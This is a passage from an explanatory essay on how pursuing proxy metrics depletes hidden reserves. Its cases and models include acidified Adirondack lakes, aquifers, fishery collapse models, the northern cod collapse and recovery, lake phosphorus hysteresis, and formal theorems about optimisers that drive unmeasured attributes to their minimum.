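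Vulnerability can also grow for reasons unrelated to the load. Waterlogged ground, for example, holds heavy metals as sulphides that barely dissolve. If the ground dries out, oxygen can turn them into soluble sulphates, and metals that accumulated over decades may start to move. This differs from the model above, in which an empty buffer only stops covering the present shortfall. If a soil holds 80 units of a pollutant and its capacity falls from 100 to 50, it can release 30 units from earlier years, even if the pollution has stopped.

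### Big Moose Lake

Big Moose Lake, in the Adirondack Mountains of New York, is the best-documented case in these two works. In 1988, Stigliani called it one of the few lakes with accurate records of acidity, upwind emissions and fish over the same period.

Sulphur emissions upwind of the lake began around 1880 and peaked by about 1920. The lake's pH stayed almost constant from 1760 to 1950, apart from a slight natural decline. It then fell by more than one unit between 1950 and 1980. Smallmouth bass, lake whitefish and longnose sucker began to disappear at the start of this period, and the more acid-resistant lake trout followed in the late 1960s.

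Stigliani estimates that between 1880 and 1950, each square metre of the surrounding land received about 50 grams of sulphur and 2.5 to 3 grams of hydrogen ions. He infers that this was enough to exhaust the soil's buffering capacity. Nobody measured acid rain there in those decades, so he made the strong assumption that the yearly load from 1920 onwards equalled a later measured value, about 1.1 grams of sulphur per square metre, and that before 1920 it was proportional to emissions. If he is right, the lake resembles the case of the constant draw, because the load had stopped growing 30 years before the pH fell rapidly.

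Researchers reconstructed the lake's pH in 1760 from diatoms, single-celled algae whose glassy shells collect in the mud on the lake bed. Some species live in acidic water and others in neutral water, so the mix of shells in each layer indicates how acidic the lake was when the layer formed. Researchers dated the more recent layers using a radioactive form of lead that decays at a known rate.

*Variability in diatom and chrysophyte assemblages and inferred pH* (Charles, Dixit and colleagues, 1991) tested how reliable this method is at Big Moose Lake by comparing three mud cores from sites 0.5 to 1 kilometre apart. Diatom-based pH estimates for similar dates in different cores had an average standard deviation of 0.10 units. A fall of more than one unit is about ten times as large, so the acidification itself is well established.

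The exact timing is less certain. The pH inferred from one core dropped below 5.5 in 1955, from another in 1967 and from the third in 1970. Errors in dating could explain part of the difference. Mud from different years can also mix, which makes a change look earlier and slower than it was.

Charles and colleagues also found that the decline in every core was gradual at first and then faster. The fastest changes took 16 to 25 years, depending on the core. The lake therefore lost its protection more gradually than the model's buffer, which goes from full protection to none in a single moment. But the fast phase was short compared with the 70 years of acid rain that preceded it.

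The lake's pH was about 5.0 when the team studied it, so a fall of more than one unit implies an earlier value of roughly 6. Because pH is logarithmic, the change would look slightly more sudden if measured as hydrogen ion concentration. If pH had fallen steadily from 6 to 5 over 30 years, the rise time would be 24 years in pH and about 20 years in concentration.

The fish losses fit the reconstruction only roughly. De Angelo (2011), in *Big Moose Lake 2010*, notes that many fish have trouble growing and reproducing below a pH of 5.5, but some species began to vanish before any of the three cores shows a pH that low. Melting snow may explain this, because in spring it carries acid into lakes with little or no contact with the soil. Fish can then be exposed to water much more acidic than a layer of mud deposited over several years would indicate.

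### Different soils fail at different times

Nobody tracked the stock of base cations around Big Moose Lake, so its depletion there is inferred from the delay. Evidence from Sweden is more direct. In the far south, the pH of the top layer of forest soil fell by about 0.7 units after 1949. According to the research that Stigliani reviews, this means hydrogen and aluminium had replaced about half of the base cations. Researchers also compared two coniferous forests over almost 60 years. The deep soil became more acidic by 0.5 to 0.7 pH units in the southwestern forest, where a lot of acid fell, but did not change significantly in the northern one, where little fell.

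Regional differences fit the model's prediction that larger buffers fail later. Central Europe received more acid than Scandinavia, and for longer, but Stigliani reports that Central European soils began to acidify about five decades later. He attributes the delay to their much larger initial buffering capacity. By the 1980s, parts of Central Europe were receiving up to ten times as much sulphur as southern Sweden, so the load was already very high when the buffers began to fail. Several researchers named aluminium leaching as a possible cause of the forest dieback there in the early 1980s. But air pollution may also have contributed, so the dieback is weaker evidence for an exhausted buffer than soil chemistry is.

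Buffering also varies within a region. *Long-term dataset on aquatic responses to concurrent climate change and recovery* (Leach, Winslow and colleagues, 2018) describes 28 Adirondack lakes. Twenty are in the most sensitive class and lie in areas with only a thin layer of glacial sediment over the rock. Another receives water from land with carbonate deposits, which protect it from acidification. *Two-Hundred-Year pH History of Woods, Sagamore, and Panther Lakes* (1988) found signs of logging around all three lakes, but only Woods Lake, which is poorly buffered, responded, and its pH rose by 0.5 to 1.0.

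Variation in buffer size makes the total harm less sudden, as widely spread personal breaking points do. Suppose many communities face the draw from the original example and their buffers range from 50 to 150 units. The smallest buffers run out in year 32 and the largest in year 49, so the failures are spread over about 16 years.

### Why recovery took decades

Emissions fell long before Big Moose Lake recovered. Majewski and Cumming (1999), in *Paleolimnological investigation of the effects of post-1970 reductions of acidic deposition*, examined a core taken from the lake in 1994. They found little change in inferred pH after 1970, although sulphate deposition had declined. Under the buffer model, one possible reason is that the remaining acid still exceeded what weathering could neutralise. Similarly, in the example, cutting the draw from 8 units to 5 reduces the harm but leaves the buffer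 empty.

The United States adopted stricter limits on sulphur emissions in 1990. Stigliani, in *The Story of Big Moose Lake*, reports that sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-fired power plants fell by 81% between 1980 and 2012. He adds that soils in the Adirondacks have been regaining base cations and that trout have returned to some lakes and streams that had lost all their fish.

At Big Moose Lake, De Angelo gives average pH values of 4.99 for 2004, 4.95 for 2006, 5.95 for 2008 and 6.32 for 2009. The last figure is close to the level before acidification, but it comes from only two samples. Individual readings in 2007 ranged from 4.98 to 5.85, so two samples can't establish a yearly average very precisely. Although the water had become less acidic, its protection against more acid was still weak. Its calcium concentration in 2009 was 1.88 parts per million, below the 2.5 that marks a lake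 as sensitive to acid.

Other lakes show a similar lag. *Response of fish assemblages to declining acidic deposition in Adirondack mountain lakes* reports that between 1990 and 2010, a group of monitored lakes' capacity to neutralise acid rose by only about a quarter as much as their sulphate fell, measured in the same units. *Long-term trends in water chemistry of acid-sensitive Swedish lakes show slow recovery* found that sulphate declined in all 30 lakes studied up to 2012. Acidity declined in 26 of them, but mostly by very little, and base cation concentrations fell in all but one.

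Refilling a buffer may not restore everything that people or wildlife lost when it failed. *A novel ecological state at Bear Pond (Adirondack Mountains, NY, USA)*, by Stager, Wiltse and colleagues, describes another lake that acidified during the twentieth century. The lake has partly recovered from the acid, but its ecosystem is in a new state. The model does not allow for this outcome because it assumes harm ends as soon as supply meets need again.

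### Groundwater as a human buffer

Groundwater under irrigated farmland is a stock that people deliberately draw on. A crop that gets the water it needs each season grows equally well whether the aquifer below is full or nearly empty. If harvests are the proxy, the amount of water left underground is an attribute the proxy omits.

If the buffer in the original example is an aquifer, farmers can irrigate fully until year 41.6, although the water has been declining since year 10. In year 40 their fields still get all 8 units they need, but only 10 units are left in the ground. Once the aquifer is empty, farmers can use only the 2 units that rain adds each year, or 24% of what the crops then need. Harvests would show no sign of trouble for four decades, but anyone who measured the water level in a well could see the decline from the second decade on and estimate the years left.

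Farmers usually get some warning before a real aquifer runs out. Pumping costs more as the water level drops, and shallow wells run dry before deep ones. Farmers may respond by switching crops or irrigating less land, which would make the decline in harvests more gradual than in the model.

Soil above an aquifer can also run out of capacity to hold pollutants, which then leak into the water. The Netherlands takes about 70% of its drinking water from the ground, and Stigliani estimates what this kind of failure costs there. Around 1990, groundwater under at least 60,000 hectares, roughly 2% of the country, needed treatment because phosphate was leaking from saturated soil. The treatment cost about $30 million a year. It would have to continue for 200 years or more even if all further pollution stopped, because the soil would go on releasing the phosphate it had stored. If the annual cost stayed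 the same, the total would be at least $6 billion.

A pesticide caused a similar problem in the Dutch province of Drenthe. Farmers used a mixture known as DD against worms that attack crops, partly because it seemed to break down quickly in the soil. Researchers later discovered that other pesticides could inhibit the bacteria that broke DD down. DD contaminated about 30,000 hectares, and according to an estimate at the time, water suppliers would have to treat the groundwater until 2050.

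## What happens when the load from a metric passes a carrying capacity?

Rain refills an aquifer at about the same rate whether the aquifer is full or nearly empty, but a fish stock recovers by breeding, so its rate of recovery depends on how many fish are left.

### A fishery judged by its catch

The carrying capacity, K, is the largest population or load that a system can support indefinitely. The simplest model of a population approaching this limit is logistic growth, in which a stock of N fish grows each year by

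rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate per fish when fish are scarce and have plenty of food and space. As N approaches K, the term in brackets shrinks to zero and growth stops. Growth is also low when there are few fish to breed. It peaks at N = K/2, where it equals rK/4.

Suppose a government judges a fishery by its yearly catch, h. The catch is the proxy, and the number of fish left in the sea is an unmentioned attribute. The stock then changes at the rate

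dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − h

With r = 0.4 and K = 1,000, growth peaks at 100 units a year, so 100 is the largest sustainable catch. To find the stock that a given catch leads to in the long run, we set dN/dt to zero and solve the quadratic equation:

N = 500 × (1 ± √(1 − h/100))

The larger solution is stable. If the stock rises above it, the catch exceeds growth and the stock shrinks back. If the stock dips slightly below it, growth exceeds the catch and the stock recovers. If the stock falls below the smaller solution, it grows too slowly to replace the catch and keeps shrinking.

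| Catch (units a year) | Long-run stock | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 854 | 146 |
| 99 | 550 | 450 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 101 | 0 | none, since every stock collapses |

As the catch rises, the two solutions move closer together until they meet at a catch of 100. Above that, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so no stock can sustain the catch. The meeting point is a fold, where a stable state ceases to exist. Raising the catch from 99 to 101 reduces the long-run stock from 550 to zero.

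The table also shows that the stock becomes fragile before the fold. At a catch of 50, a disaster would have to kill more than 80% of the fish to cause a collapse, but at a catch of 99, losing a fifth of them is enough. A stock near the fold also recovers more slowly from a bad year, which might serve as a warning.

### A jump in the long-run state can take a century

A fold is a jump in the level at which the stock eventually settles. We can't tell from the fold alone how quickly the stock gets there. Suppose the stock has settled at 550 with a catch of 99, and the government then raises the catch.

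| New catch | Years from 550 to 450 | Years from 450 to zero | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 79 | 34 | 113 |
| 110 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 120 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 150 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

At a catch of 101, growth almost replaces the fish that are caught, so the stock shrinks by only 2 units in the first year and by even less when it is near 500. By the time 100 units are left, it is losing 65 a year. At a catch of 150, the stock falls quickly from the start. Both catches are past the same fold, but only the larger one wipes out the stock within a decade.

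Suppose the catch starts at zero in an untouched sea and rises by one unit a year, like a steadily widening proxy gap. The catch reaches the sustainable limit in year 100, but the stock takes time to fall to its long-run level and still stands at 634. It drops to 500 in year 114 and to zero in year 127. The catch keeps rising at the same rate until then, so someone who looked only at the catch would see nothing wrong until the fish were gone.

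If harm is the loss of food, its rise time in this example is zero, however slowly the fish stock declined. This result depends on the unrealistic assumption that boats can take the full catch from a stock that has almost disappeared.

### Fixed catch and fixed effort

Suppose the government fixes the amount of fishing instead, for example the number of boats and the days they spend at sea. If each boat's catch is proportional to the stock, the fleet takes a constant share f of the fish, and h = fN. The long-run stock is then

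N = K(1 − f/r)

| Share taken each year | Long-run stock | Long-run catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 750 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.21 | 475 | 99.75 |
| 0.30 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.39 | 25 | 9.75 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The long-run stock declines in a straight line as effort increases, with no fold. A catch 1% above the best level destroys the fishery, but effort 1% above the best level lowers the long-run catch by 0.01%. As the stock shrinks, the boats catch less, which relieves the pressure on the remaining fish.

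If fishing effort increases slowly and steadily from 0.2 to 0.4, the lost catch grows with the square of the excess effort. The loss has a rise time of 63% of the period, the same as for the quadratic damage function. The fish and their carrying capacity are identical under both fishing rules, so the choice of rule causes the sudden collapse.

This protection depends on boats catching less as the stock shrinks. Suppose fish gather in dense schools and boats know where to look, so the catch is proportional to the square root of the stock. Quartering the stock then only halves the catch. The fold returns because the fleet takes a larger share of the fish as the stock declines. With the same r and K, once effort passes about 9% above the level that gives the largest catch, the long-run stock drops from 333 to zero.

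### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, and Europeans have fished them since the late fifteenth century. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, put the average catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year, with no obvious sign of decline. Large trawlers then began to fish the dense groups that cod form to spawn, and the catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. According to U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, the total weight of cod aged three and over fell from just over 2.5 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 500,000 tonnes by the mid-1970s.

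Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in 1977 and reduced foreign fishing. Managers planned to take about 20% of the fishable stock each year, and less while it recovered. The stock grew. Although the plan set the catch as a share of the stock, the yearly catch was nearly constant from 1982 to 1989, staying between about 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes.

To take a fixed share of the fish, managers have to know how many there are. They relied partly on the catch per unit of effort (such as the weight of fish a trawler lands per hour of fishing), which is itself a proxy. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, a 1991 account by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, scientists at Canada's fisheries department, reports that this catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. By 1991, the scientists attributed part of the increase to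 more efficient boats.

Harris similarly concluded that scientists had mistaken the boats' rising efficiency for growth in the stock. Efficiency rose sharply between 1980 and 1985, while crews gained experience and better equipment. To illustrate the effect, he estimated the 1988 fishing mortality, a measure of how fast fishing kills fish, from catch rates alone. The estimate was 0.34 using data from 1978 onwards, but 0.57 using only data from 1985 onwards.

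The behaviour of the fish probably also helped keep catch rates high. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* compared the hauls of research vessels between 1981 and 1992. The share with less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% to 97%, and the share with 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But about 1.5% of hauls contained more than 500 kg throughout the period, and these dense patches disappeared only after 1992. The cod had vanished from much of the sea, but a crew that could find the remaining schools would still have filled its nets. The paper concludes that cod became easier to catch as the stock declined, much like the fish in the square-root example.

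Research surveys don't target schools of fish, and they consistently gave lower estimates of the stock than commercial catch rates did. As Baird and colleagues recount, assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two, without justification for that weighting. In 1986 an unusually high survey result brought the two measures closer. The following year's assessment put cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later data suggested that the true figure for 1986 was about 60% of the assessors' estimate, and that the high survey result had been an anomaly.

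By early 1989, the revised figures implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes under the existing policy. The government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which scientists expected to leave the stock about the same size a year later. This matters for the explanation because the assessors had already corrected much of their error by then.

Harris reported in February 1990 that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the planned rate. He estimated the current rate at 0.45 or higher. At 0.45, fishing would kill about 36% of the fish in a year if they had no other causes of death. He called for an immediate cut to 0.30 and then to 0.20. But he saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival, and he warned that catch data were still unreliable. Fishers may have been discarding more than 30,000 tonnes a year uncounted.

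Canada imposed a moratorium on fishing northern cod in 1992, though it still allowed limited inshore fishing in most years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod* (2006) put the offshore stock's average survey index for 2003–2005 at less than 2% of its 1980s average, and at about 1% for spawning fish. *The fall and future of Newfoundland's cod fishery* (2000) describes how people lost their livelihoods in places with few alternatives. Its model suggests that heavy fishing creates more jobs at first but eventually destroys the stock.

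Researchers still disagree about how much the catch rates contributed to the collapse. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) argues that optimistic assessments can contribute to overfishing by raising catch limits and encouraging the industry to build too much capacity. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* agrees that catch rates inflated the estimated stock in some years, but finds no evidence that scientists' assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

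### Was it only overfishing?

Ransom Myers and his colleagues built much of the case that overfishing caused cod stocks to collapse. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied 20 cod stocks and found very high fishing mortality in the years before the collapses. Survival was not unusually low among the young fish that should have supplied the breeding stock. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, the same researchers found no drop in the number of young fish joining six Canadian stocks, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%.

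They also found that the remaining spawners could still produce many offspring each. This is evidence against the idea that the cod collapsed because they failed to breed at low numbers, but not against the fold in the fishery model. Logistic growth assumes that growth per fish is highest when fish are scarce, and a fixed catch can still wipe them out.

Other researchers think something besides fishing killed most of the cod. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality jumped from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. About a third of the fish die from natural causes in a year at a rate of 0.4, compared with 92% at a rate of 2.5. The department links periods of high natural mortality to shortages of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, and the capelin stock collapsed in 1991.

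This estimate depends heavily on how scientists model the missing fish. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the department's model, which assumed that natural mortality spiked between 1991 and 1994, to a rate above 2 for most ages. That version also limited the true catch before the moratorium to 1.5 times the reported landings, so it would have to count any fishing deaths above that limit as natural.

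In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) questioned another assumption. The biologists who had blamed natural mortality treated survey errors for fish of different ages as independent. But a survey that misses a whole school undercounts several ages at once, and the missing fish can be mistaken for a surge in deaths.

One way to combine the explanations is to consider the effect of cold water. The Resilience Alliance, a network of researchers who study ecosystem change, describes a cold period off Newfoundland from 1984 to 1998 as the longest and most severe since 1950. Cod had survived earlier cold periods, but by this time decades of fishing had removed many of the older females, which lay the most eggs and have hardier young.

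The fishery model shows how fishing and cold water can both be responsible for a collapse. If a colder sea lowers r from 0.4 to 0.3, the largest sustainable catch falls from 100 to 75. A catch held constant at 90 would then pass the fold. The near-constant cod catch of the 1980s fits this pattern, but the records aren't enough to establish that the stock crossed a fold. A large enough rise in natural mortality would have caused a steep decline under any fishing rule.

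The simple model also fails to explain the recovery. With r = 0.4 and no fishing, a stock at 1% of its carrying capacity would reach half of it in less than 12 years. The actual recovery has taken far longer, although nobody fitted this growth rate to cod. The more likely reason is that conditions changed. In *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025), the department's scientists blamed a lack of capelin for the slow recovery, and they expected capelin to remain at about 10% of its level before the collapse.

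### Northern cod in 2025 and 2026

The stock has grown quickly in the past two years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that spawning fish weighed 338,000 tonnes in 2024, 449,000 tonnes in 2025 and 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026. It now places the stock in its "healthy zone", with 70% probability. Natural mortality has declined since 2020, and capelin are close to their highest level since the collapse.

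The department ended the moratorium in 2024. The quota was 18,000 tonnes that year, 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 tonnes in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Reported catches rose from about 15,700 tonnes in 2024 to 28,200 tonnes in 2025.

Part of the improvement in the stock's official status comes from a lower limit for classing it as critical. In 2021 the department put the stock at 52% of that limit. A revised method later put the same year's stock at 116%. Regular and colleagues note that both methods gave about 400,000 tonnes of spawning fish, and that the limit had dropped by roughly 40%. The revision had a scientific reason, since it rested on data going back to 1954. But the department cautions that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the amount of fish alone would justify. In the 1970s, managers aimed for 1.2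 to 1.8 million tonnes of spawners, two to three times the current estimate.

In *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), Oceana Canada objects to these revised benchmarks and to the latest quota. It counts more than 65,000 tonnes of total removals, including those by foreign fleets and recreational fishers. In *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), Fisheries and Oceans Canada defends the decision as sustainable and gives a total harvest rate of 12%, far below the rates of the 1980s.

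The department's projections show a moderate risk. With removals of about 64,300 tonnes a year, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% with no fishing. The chance that it will be critical is 5%. These figures assume that capelin stay near their recent average, and the department says capelin are hard to predict.

The risk also depends on how quickly managers respond. The "healthy zone" begins at 80% of the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch, which would be 400 units in the fishery model. A fixed catch of 99 would wipe out a stock of that size. Canada sets its quota every year, so it can avoid this outcome if it detects a decline and cuts the catch in time. But declines are hard to detect. Recent returns of tagged fish conflict with the surveys and reported catches, and scientists have left the tagging data from 2020 onwards out of the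 model until they understand why.

### Why a lake may not recover when pollution falls

Reversing a collapse may require reducing the load to well below the level that caused it, an effect called hysteresis. Lakes polluted with phosphorus are the standard example. If a region judges its farms by their harvests, farmers have a reason to use more fertiliser, and some of the phosphorus in it washes into lakes, where it feeds algae that turn clear water green and cloudy.

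Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modelled the phosphorus in a lake with a single equation. With one choice of values, it is

dx/dt = a − 0.8x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and a is the load arriving from land. The lake loses phosphorus at a rate of 0.8x, as water flows out and particles sink. The last term is the rate at which mud on the lake bed releases phosphorus back into the water. It is close to zero while x is well below 1, reaches half its maximum at x = 1, and then levels off.

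This recycling allows the same load to support two different lakes.

| Load, a | Phosphorus in a clear lake | Phosphorus in a cloudy lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | no such state |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 | no such state | 2.00 |

Suppose the load rises slowly from zero. The lake stays clear until the load reaches about 0.51, where the clear state disappears at a fold. Phosphorus then climbs from 0.74 to about 1.88. If people respond by reducing the load to 0.5, phosphorus barely falls, because the mud now supplies more of it than the land does. The lake clears only after they bring the load below about 0.14, a cut of 72%, where the cloudy state disappears at a second fold.

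At a load of 0.3, the lake's state depends on its history. It becomes clear if x starts below 1 and cloudy if x starts above 1. As with the empty buffer, the same load can produce two levels of harm, but for a different reason. Past loads still affect a buffer because it takes time to refill, whereas a cloudy lake with a load of 0.3 will stay cloudy forever if nothing else changes.

How hard it is for the lake to recover depends on how quickly it loses phosphorus. At loss rates above about 2.03, the folds vanish and the lake improves steadily as the load falls. At rates below about 0.69, the lake stays cloudy even with no load. The rate used here, 0.8, is between these limits but close to the lower one.

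A lake can stay damaged for years after the pollution entering it falls. Meyers, in a summary for the Resilience Alliance, reports that a new treatment plant in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota from outside by 80%. By 1981, the water near the bottom still lacked oxygen because the sediment was releasing phosphorus. This is good evidence that the lake was recycling phosphorus, but eight years is too short to tell whether it had settled into a second stable state or was recovering slowly.

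The folds can also move. According to lecture slides from ICTP, a research institute in Trieste, phosphorus building up in the sediment makes the clear state less resilient and the cloudy state more resilient. A load that was safe for decades can then become unsafe. Soil poses a similar problem. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* describes farmland so rich in phosphorus that restoring lakes would require cutting erosion sharply as well as reducing phosphorus inputs.

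### Overshoot

Overshoot happens when people learn about a carrying capacity too late to keep the load below it. Buffers and flawed proxies are common causes of the delay. Canadian cod boats had been fishing at twice the planned rate for about 11 years before assessors discovered it. The excess load may then damage the capacity itself, as when heavy fishing removes the older females that a stock needs to recover.

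Suppose a system can support a load of 100, and the load passes this level while growing by 2 units a year. People notice only after a delay, and from then on they reduce the load by 2 units a year. Meanwhile, each year of excess permanently destroys capacity equal to 5% of the excess:

dC/dt = −0.05 × (L − C)

where L is the load and C is the capacity.

If the excess did no damage, the load would peak at 120 after a 10-year delay and take another 10 years to return to 100. With the damage included, the capacity keeps falling while the load comes down, so the load takes 21 years to fall back to the capacity, which by then is 78.

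| Delay before people respond | Capacity that remains |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 97 |
| 10 years | 78 |
| 13 years | 27 |
| 15 years | 0 |

The outcome worsens slowly at first and then very quickly. After about 14 years, the excess reaches 40 units and destroys 2 units of capacity a year, as fast as people can reduce the load. If they start reducing the load later than that, it stays above the remaining capacity. With a delay of 15 years, the capacity runs out 33 years after the cuts begin, although the load has halved by then and is well below the original capacity of 100.

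The faster people can reduce the load, the longer they can wait before starting without losing all of the capacity. If they reduce it by 2 units a year, they can wait a little over 13 years, and at 4 units a year, a little over 19.

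## Why would pursuing a metric use up reserves?

Keeping a reserve means giving up some output now. Water left in an aquifer doesn't irrigate this year's crops, and fish left in the sea don't add to this year's catch. Metrics such as the harvest or the catch seldom include what remains, so people can raise them by drawing on the reserve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalized this observation as a theorem.

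### Why an optimiser spends what the metric omits

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each attribute of the world has a lower bound, and raising any attribute improves human welfare but uses up limited resources. A reserve fits this model as an attribute that the proxy leaves out, because having more of it makes people better off but takes up resources.

Theorem 1 holds that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

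1. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state in which the reserve is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce the reserve slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the reserve, but some resources become free.
3. Spend those resources on an attribute in the proxy. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score.
4. The original state therefore didn't maximise the proxy, so the optimiser would not have settled there.

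The proof does not depend on how valuable the reserve is to people. If keeping a reserve lowers the metric, the optimiser will use it up, whether it is vital or useless.

The result depends on the reserve not raising the proxy. If a government judges a fishery by its total catch over 50 years, fish left in the sea raise the score, so the optimiser has a reason to keep some of them. The argument is strongest for metrics that cover a short period, such as quarterly profit or yearly harvest.

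### An example with four attributes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender, the proxy measures two of four attributes and leaves out diversity and well-being. Welfare is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

To work through this by hand, assume the two measured attributes both equal m, the two unmeasured ones both equal n, and none can fall below zero. If the system uses all its resources, then 2m² + 2n² = 100, so n = √(50 − m²).

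| Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Proxy | Total welfare | Welfare lost per unit of proxy gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 | 13 |

The last gains in the proxy reduce welfare about 50 times as much per unit as the first gains do, even though welfare is a plain sum. This happens because of the constraint, under which raising an attribute from 7 to 8 takes 15 units of resources (64 − 49), while raising one from 1 to 2 takes only 3. By the third row, a small amount of resources would add seven times as much welfare if used for the unmeasured attributes instead of the measured ones.

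A different constraint can remove the effect. If the attributes themselves, rather than their squares, had to add up to at most 20, moving resources between them would leave total welfare at 20.

The effect on welfare also depends on where the system starts. If it starts with 3 units of each measured attribute and 6.4 of each unmeasured one, welfare first rises from 18.8 to 20. People remain better off than at the start until each measured attribute passes 6.4, which is 91% of its maximum.

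To judge how sudden the harm is, we can measure the gap as the amount of resources moved away from the unmeasured attributes, which each start at 5 units. If resources move at a constant rate, the rise time is 53% of the period. This is somewhat more sudden than the 63% for the quadratic damage function, but still too gradual to call a collapse.

Suppose people need at least 1 unit of each unmeasured attribute, as they need some minimum of clean water. The attributes fall to this minimum when the proxy reaches 14, or 99% of its maximum. Stopping there would meet everyone's needs and sacrifice only 1% of the proxy. An optimiser that pursues only the proxy continues to the maximum, which pushes the unmeasured attributes below what people need.

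### How far can welfare fall?

Theorem 2 adds two conditions under which welfare eventually falls below any given level, whereas Theorem 1 doesn't establish that the final state is bad. The first condition, compactness, means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes people too badly off. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

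Neth's example of happiness and beauty satisfies the condition. The total was about 4.25 with beauty at its lower bound of zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would reduce it to −10 to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be −5.7. The total would be about −96 with a lower bound of −100.

Neth objects that Theorem 2 therefore shows a danger only in worlds with low enough lower bounds, not in the world as it is. In his example, people who start with 2 units of each good avoid a loss only because the lower bound is zero.

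He also points out that compactness excludes any welfare scale with a worst possible level. If welfare can't go below 0, every state that the resource constraint allows has welfare of at least 0. This includes states with attributes at minus a million, which count because compactness ignores the attributes' lower bounds. The set of acceptable states then has no lower limit, so the theorem doesn't apply. Yet pursuing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad life can get.

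Neither theorem gives a speed, so the change from one row of the table above to the next could take a month or a thousand years.

Neth's own two conditions work with real lower bounds and limited welfare scales, though they also don't determine how fast harm would occur. Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, maximising it leaves people worse off than they are now, because no gain could make up for driving some attribute left out of the proxy to its minimum.

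The four-attribute example meets Actual Balance when people start with 5 units of each attribute. With diversity at zero, the highest possible total is 17.3, from 5.77 units of each of the other three, which is less than the starting total of 20. People can still lose when the condition fails. If they start with 4 units of each attribute and some idle resources, their total of 16 is below 17.3, so Actual Balance doesn't hold. Maximising the proxy still reduces their total to 14.1, because it removes both unmeasured attributes, not just one.

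Whether Actual Balance holds for a real reserve depends on what people can get in exchange for it. No increase in harvests would compensate a town for losing all its drinking water, but a factory that runs down an oversized stock of spare parts may be better off. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the world is already somewhat balanced and that things are the way they are for some reason. This argument is less convincing for reserves that exist by accident.

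### Reserves against the wrong shocks

Designers usually keep reserves against the hazards they know about. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) showed that optimisation can still leave a system fragile, because it puts the reserves where designers expect trouble.

The model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each with a tree or empty. A spark lands on one site and burns any tree there, along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. Empty sites produce no timber, but they stop fires from spreading.

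If trees grow at random, planting more of them raises the yield only up to a critical density. Above that density, a single connected cluster spans the forest, and one spark can burn much of it. A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can get a far higher yield. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each where it raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. The empty sites formed firebreaks, many where sparks were common and few where they were rare.

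*Re-inventing Willis* notes in its account of the model that fire roads cost money per mile to maintain. Suppose a planner can afford six firebreaks for a forest with 120 trees in each half, and 90% of sparks land in the western half. The firebreaks divide the forest into blocks, and each spark burns only the block where it lands.

| Firebreaks (west, east) | Expected loss if 90% of sparks land in the west | Expected loss if 90% land in the east |
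|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 24 trees | 56 trees |
| 3 and 3 | 30 trees | 30 trees |

The first plan is best for the expected sparks and would score highest on a metric based on past fires. But if the pattern of sparks reverses, the plan loses almost twice as many trees as the even split.

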